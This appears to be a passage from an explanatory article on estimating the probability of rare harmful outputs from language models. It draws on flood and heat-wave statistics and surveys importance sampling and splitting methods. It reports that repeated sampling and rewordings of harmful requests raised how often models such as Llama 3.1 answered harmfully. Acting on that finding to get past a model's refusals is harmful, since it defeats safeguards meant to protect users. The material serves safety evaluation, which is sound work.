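With ξ set to zero, the estimated hundred-year flood is σ × ln(2 × 100), or 5.3σ, above the threshold. The return period of that flood is actually 1.53^10/2, or about 35 years, if the true ξ is 0.1, and about 950 years if it is −0.1. Building a levee that overtops every 35 years instead of every hundred is a serious mistake, but both return periods are within a factor of ten of the estimated 100 years.

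The difference comes from how far the curve has to reach. For small values of ξ, the chance of passing a level changes by a factor of about

exp[ξ(y/σ)²/2]

A small error in ξ changes the logarithm of the probability in proportion to the square of the distance. The developer's distance is 3.3 times the hydrologist's, so the same error has about 11 times the effect. If the true ξ is 0.01, the hundred-year flood happens about 15% more often than estimated, and the one-in-a-billion failure happens about four times as often as estimated.

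The next table shows how a larger error changes the developer's curve at several distances. The first column gives each level's return period if ξ is zero.

| Estimated return period, in queries | Level above the threshold | Return period if ξ is 0.1 | Return period if ξ is −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.0σ | 1,160 | 20,900 |
| 6,000 | 5.7σ | 1,820 | 93,000 |
| 100,000 | 8.5σ | 9,500 | 3.9 billion |
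| 1 million | 10.8σ | 31,000 | never reached |
| 1 billion | 17.7σ | 540,000 | never reached |

More prompts would improve the estimate only slowly. The standard error of ξ would have to fall to about 0.0125 for an error of that size to change the one-in-a-billion estimate by at most a factor of ten. That takes 6,400 exceedances, or 128,000 prompts.

Hydrologists' rules of thumb would limit the developer to a much shorter forecast. The rule that limits a return period to twice the record allows a forecast for 6,000 queries, and the British five-times rule allows one for 600. A service that answers a billion queries a day handles 6,000 in about half a second. Dam engineers accept ratios of 100 to 200 when they have extra evidence, but even those would extend the forecast to only 300,000 to 600,000 queries. To forecast a one-in-a-billion failure, the developer would need 500 million prompts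 under the twice-the-record rule and five billion under the British rule.

The table suggests that these rules are reasonable for language models, though nobody designed them for that use. At 6,000 queries, an error of 0.1 in ξ makes the estimated return period wrong by a factor of about 3 in one direction and 16 in the other, which is not much worse than the error for the hundred-year flood.

### Running the model again

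A developer can give a model the same prompt as often as the budget allows, and each response is a new draw from the same distribution. The developer can therefore measure a prompt's elicitation probability directly instead of extrapolating to it. Hydrologists cannot rerun a storm such as the one that flooded the Ahr valley in July 2021.

Repeated runs find many failures that a single run misses. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen 2.5 at first, but more after 1,000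 samples per request.

Simple counting requires many runs when failures are rare. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 with a typical error of 30% takes about 110,000 runs, and a probability of one in a billion takes about 11 billion.

Importance sampling reduces this cost. The tester samples from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each response to correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes response x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. From k responses of the altered model, the estimate for the original is

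(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times and the altered model does so half the time, with every harmful answer made more likely by the same factor. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 responses are harmful, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate, 0.0001. The typical error is under 5%.

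Angell and colleagues make their altered model by adjusting the original's internal activity so that harmful answers become more likely. They report matching the results of simple counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their check is weakest for probabilities this low. They compared the estimates with counts from 10,000 samples of the original model, which would contain one such failure on average and none 37% of the time. They also excluded requests with no failures from the comparison.

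The method can fail without an obvious sign. Suppose the harmful answers in the example come in two equally common kinds, and the altered model produces the second kind only once in 100,000 responses. In 199 out of 200 tests, the 500 samples will contain none of the second kind, so the estimate will be about half the true value. In the remaining test, a single answer with a weight of 5 will make the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimates average to the correct value over many tests, but a developer usually runs only one.

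Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether particular tokens (words or pieces of words) appeared in the text. For token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as simple counting, even after accounting for training the altered model. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

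A factor of 16 is large, but the tail fit could not reliably be used to distinguish 1 failure per billion queries from 1,900. Importance sampling does better because the rare event occurs in its samples, so it needs no assumption about the tail. But each estimate covers only one event and one prompt.

### Rewordings and unseen prompts

Rewording a request can change the elicitation probability so much that a precise estimate for one wording can badly understate the request's overall risk. In one case from Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.1's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 1.3 in ten million for the original wording to 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings. If users chose among those rewordings equally often, the average chance would be at least 0.28/25, or 1.1%. A developer who measured only the original wording would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 86,000 (our calculation).

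The worst of 25 estimates is likely to be too high by chance, so the researchers checked a subset of 100 requests by sampling 100 answers to each prompt and counting the harmful ones. Llama 3.1 gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. Rewording therefore had a real effect, even if some individual estimates were off.

Their forecasts for unseen prompts use the measured elicitation probabilities without fitting a tail. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

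1 − F(τ)^n

This worked for new rewordings of the same requests, but the formula cannot forecast probabilities above the highest one measured in the evaluation. Above that value, F equals 1, so the forecast risk is zero for any number of prompts. A developer who wants to forecast higher probabilities still has to fit a tail.

### Splitting one rare event into common ones

Splitting avoids the need for an altered model by reaching a rare event in stages. With a series of rising levels L₁ to L_K on some score s, where the last level defines the event,

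P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten, the probability of passing all nine is one in a billion. The tester keeps the samples that pass the first level, copies them, varies the copies at random without letting them fall back below that level, and repeats the process at the next level. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the estimate would have a typical error of about 28%. Simple counting would need about 12 billion samples to match that accuracy. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the error is larger.

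Research on such small probabilities in language models started with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. To find the true probabilities, they ran small models on more than four billion random inputs. They also used importance sampling to search for the inputs most likely to produce the token.

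Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the same problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They tested it on models with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated zero. Splitting was less biased than the strongest alternative, which tended to overestimate, but splitting's errors varied more from token to token. The alternative did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily.

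Parulekar and Liu vary the model's internal activations instead of its input text, so their method can count internal states that no real input would produce. They have not tested it on models of modern size. Even the true probabilities are uncertain for one-in-a-billion events, because four billion inputs contain only about four of them.

Splitting can also work on responses while the model is still writing them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses to one prompt and pause them at regular points. They group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in a failure, copy responses in the groups that seem more likely to fail, and drop some from crowded groups. Each response has a weight that accounts for the copying and dropping, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

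For example, 100 unfinished responses start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look dangerous. The tester replaces those two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduces the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196. Each group keeps its total weight. If five of the 50 dangerous copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

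Liu and colleagues used 14,336 samples to estimate the chance that a 33-million-parameter model would write a toxic children's story, which was about 1.2 in 100,000. The best version of their method was only about twice as efficient as simple counting, and the spread between repeated estimates was still larger than the probability itself. Efficiency depended on how they grouped the responses. Grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than simple counting, because the first few words of a story rarely indicate how it will turn out. The better versions grouped early text by the model's internal activity instead. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 on harmful requests, but the main results cover only probabilities between about 0.25% and 4%.

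Splitting has an advantage when the definition of failure changes. After sampling, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold so that milder stories also counted. The versions of splitting that used internal activity estimated the new total from the same samples, with errors of about 1% to 2%. Importance sampling missed more than half of it, because its altered model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. A developer who expects to revise the grader may therefore prefer splitting even where it saves less computing power.

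The methods have so far reached very different combinations of rarity and model size.

| Method | Models tested | Rarest events tested |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Five open models, including Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | About 1 in 10,000 with a direct check |
| Importance sampling, Yang and colleagues | About 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | 1 in a billion |
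| Splitting on internal activity, Parulekar and Liu | One to four layers | 1 in a billion |
| Splitting during writing, Liu and colleagues | 33 million parameters | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| Splitting during writing, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | About 1 in 400 |

A related technique from statistical physics also worked poorly on rarer events. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used it in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* to study how often an 8-million-parameter story model would write something very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story short, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version according to its readability. They then combined samples from several searches to estimate probabilities under the original model. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000,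 it found none.

### Simulated weather as a longer record

Climate scientists can run a simulated atmosphere for thousands of years, which hydrologists cannot do with a real river. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used splitting to estimate the frequency of week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest. Their climate model, PlaSim, is simple enough that they could also run it 50,000 times without splitting and use the results as ground truth.

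Researchers ran simulations of a summer in batches of 400. At regular intervals, an AI weather model forecast how hot each simulated summer would become, and the researchers copied the runs forecast to be hottest and stopped others. With this technique, called splitting, the estimated return periods were accurate up to 50,000 years, compared with only about 50 years for 400 runs without it.

The researchers also fitted generalized Pareto tails to sets of 400 ordinary runs, as a hydrologist would with a 400-year record. The correct return periods fell within the range of these fits, but for return periods of around 10,000 years the range was up to four times as wide as with splitting. Extrapolating from 400 years to 10,000 is a ratio of only 25, far below the developer's 330,000.

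Splitting needed a good way to choose which simulations to copy here too. When Lancelin and colleagues copied the simulations that were already hottest, the return-period curve flattened after about 100 years and wrongly suggested an upper limit to heat waves. Using the AI model to choose simulations worked much better. But when they used it instead of the climate model to generate all the weather, the return periods were wrong even for events expected every few decades.

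These results show that splitting can find PlaSim's extremes, but the researchers leave open whether those match the real atmosphere's. For floods, a hydrologist would also have to simulate how the rain runs off the land, which adds another source of error. A developer has the advantage that they can test the same model that users will query, though they still have to simulate the users.

### Prompts nobody sampled

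Suppose the developer now reruns all 3,000 prompts with a perfect version of these methods and finds that every elicitation probability is below one in a billion. If real queries were all like the sampled ones, a billion of them would produce less than one failure on average.

But the sample may have missed a kind of prompt. If that kind made up 0.1% of real queries and the model always failed on it, a billion queries would produce a million failures, the same upper limit that the rule of three gave before any reruns. Measuring the sampled prompts more precisely does not lower this limit unless the developer also assumes something about the prompts outside the sample.

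Splitting can search through prompts as well as responses, but only within a distribution that the tester has defined. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* turns random numbers into strings of tokens and uses them as prompts. It then varies the prompts that produced the worst responses and repeats this at higher levels of severity. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so the researchers could use it on commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. Because the prompts do not come from real users, the researchers describe the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

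Angell and colleagues propose building a model of ordinary users and estimating failure rates from the prompts it writes. Longer conversations would need such a model too, because the user's next message depends on the previous answer. A simulated user would have the same weakness as simulated weather. If it never wrote a certain kind of prompt, the estimate would include no failures from such prompts, however often real users wrote them.
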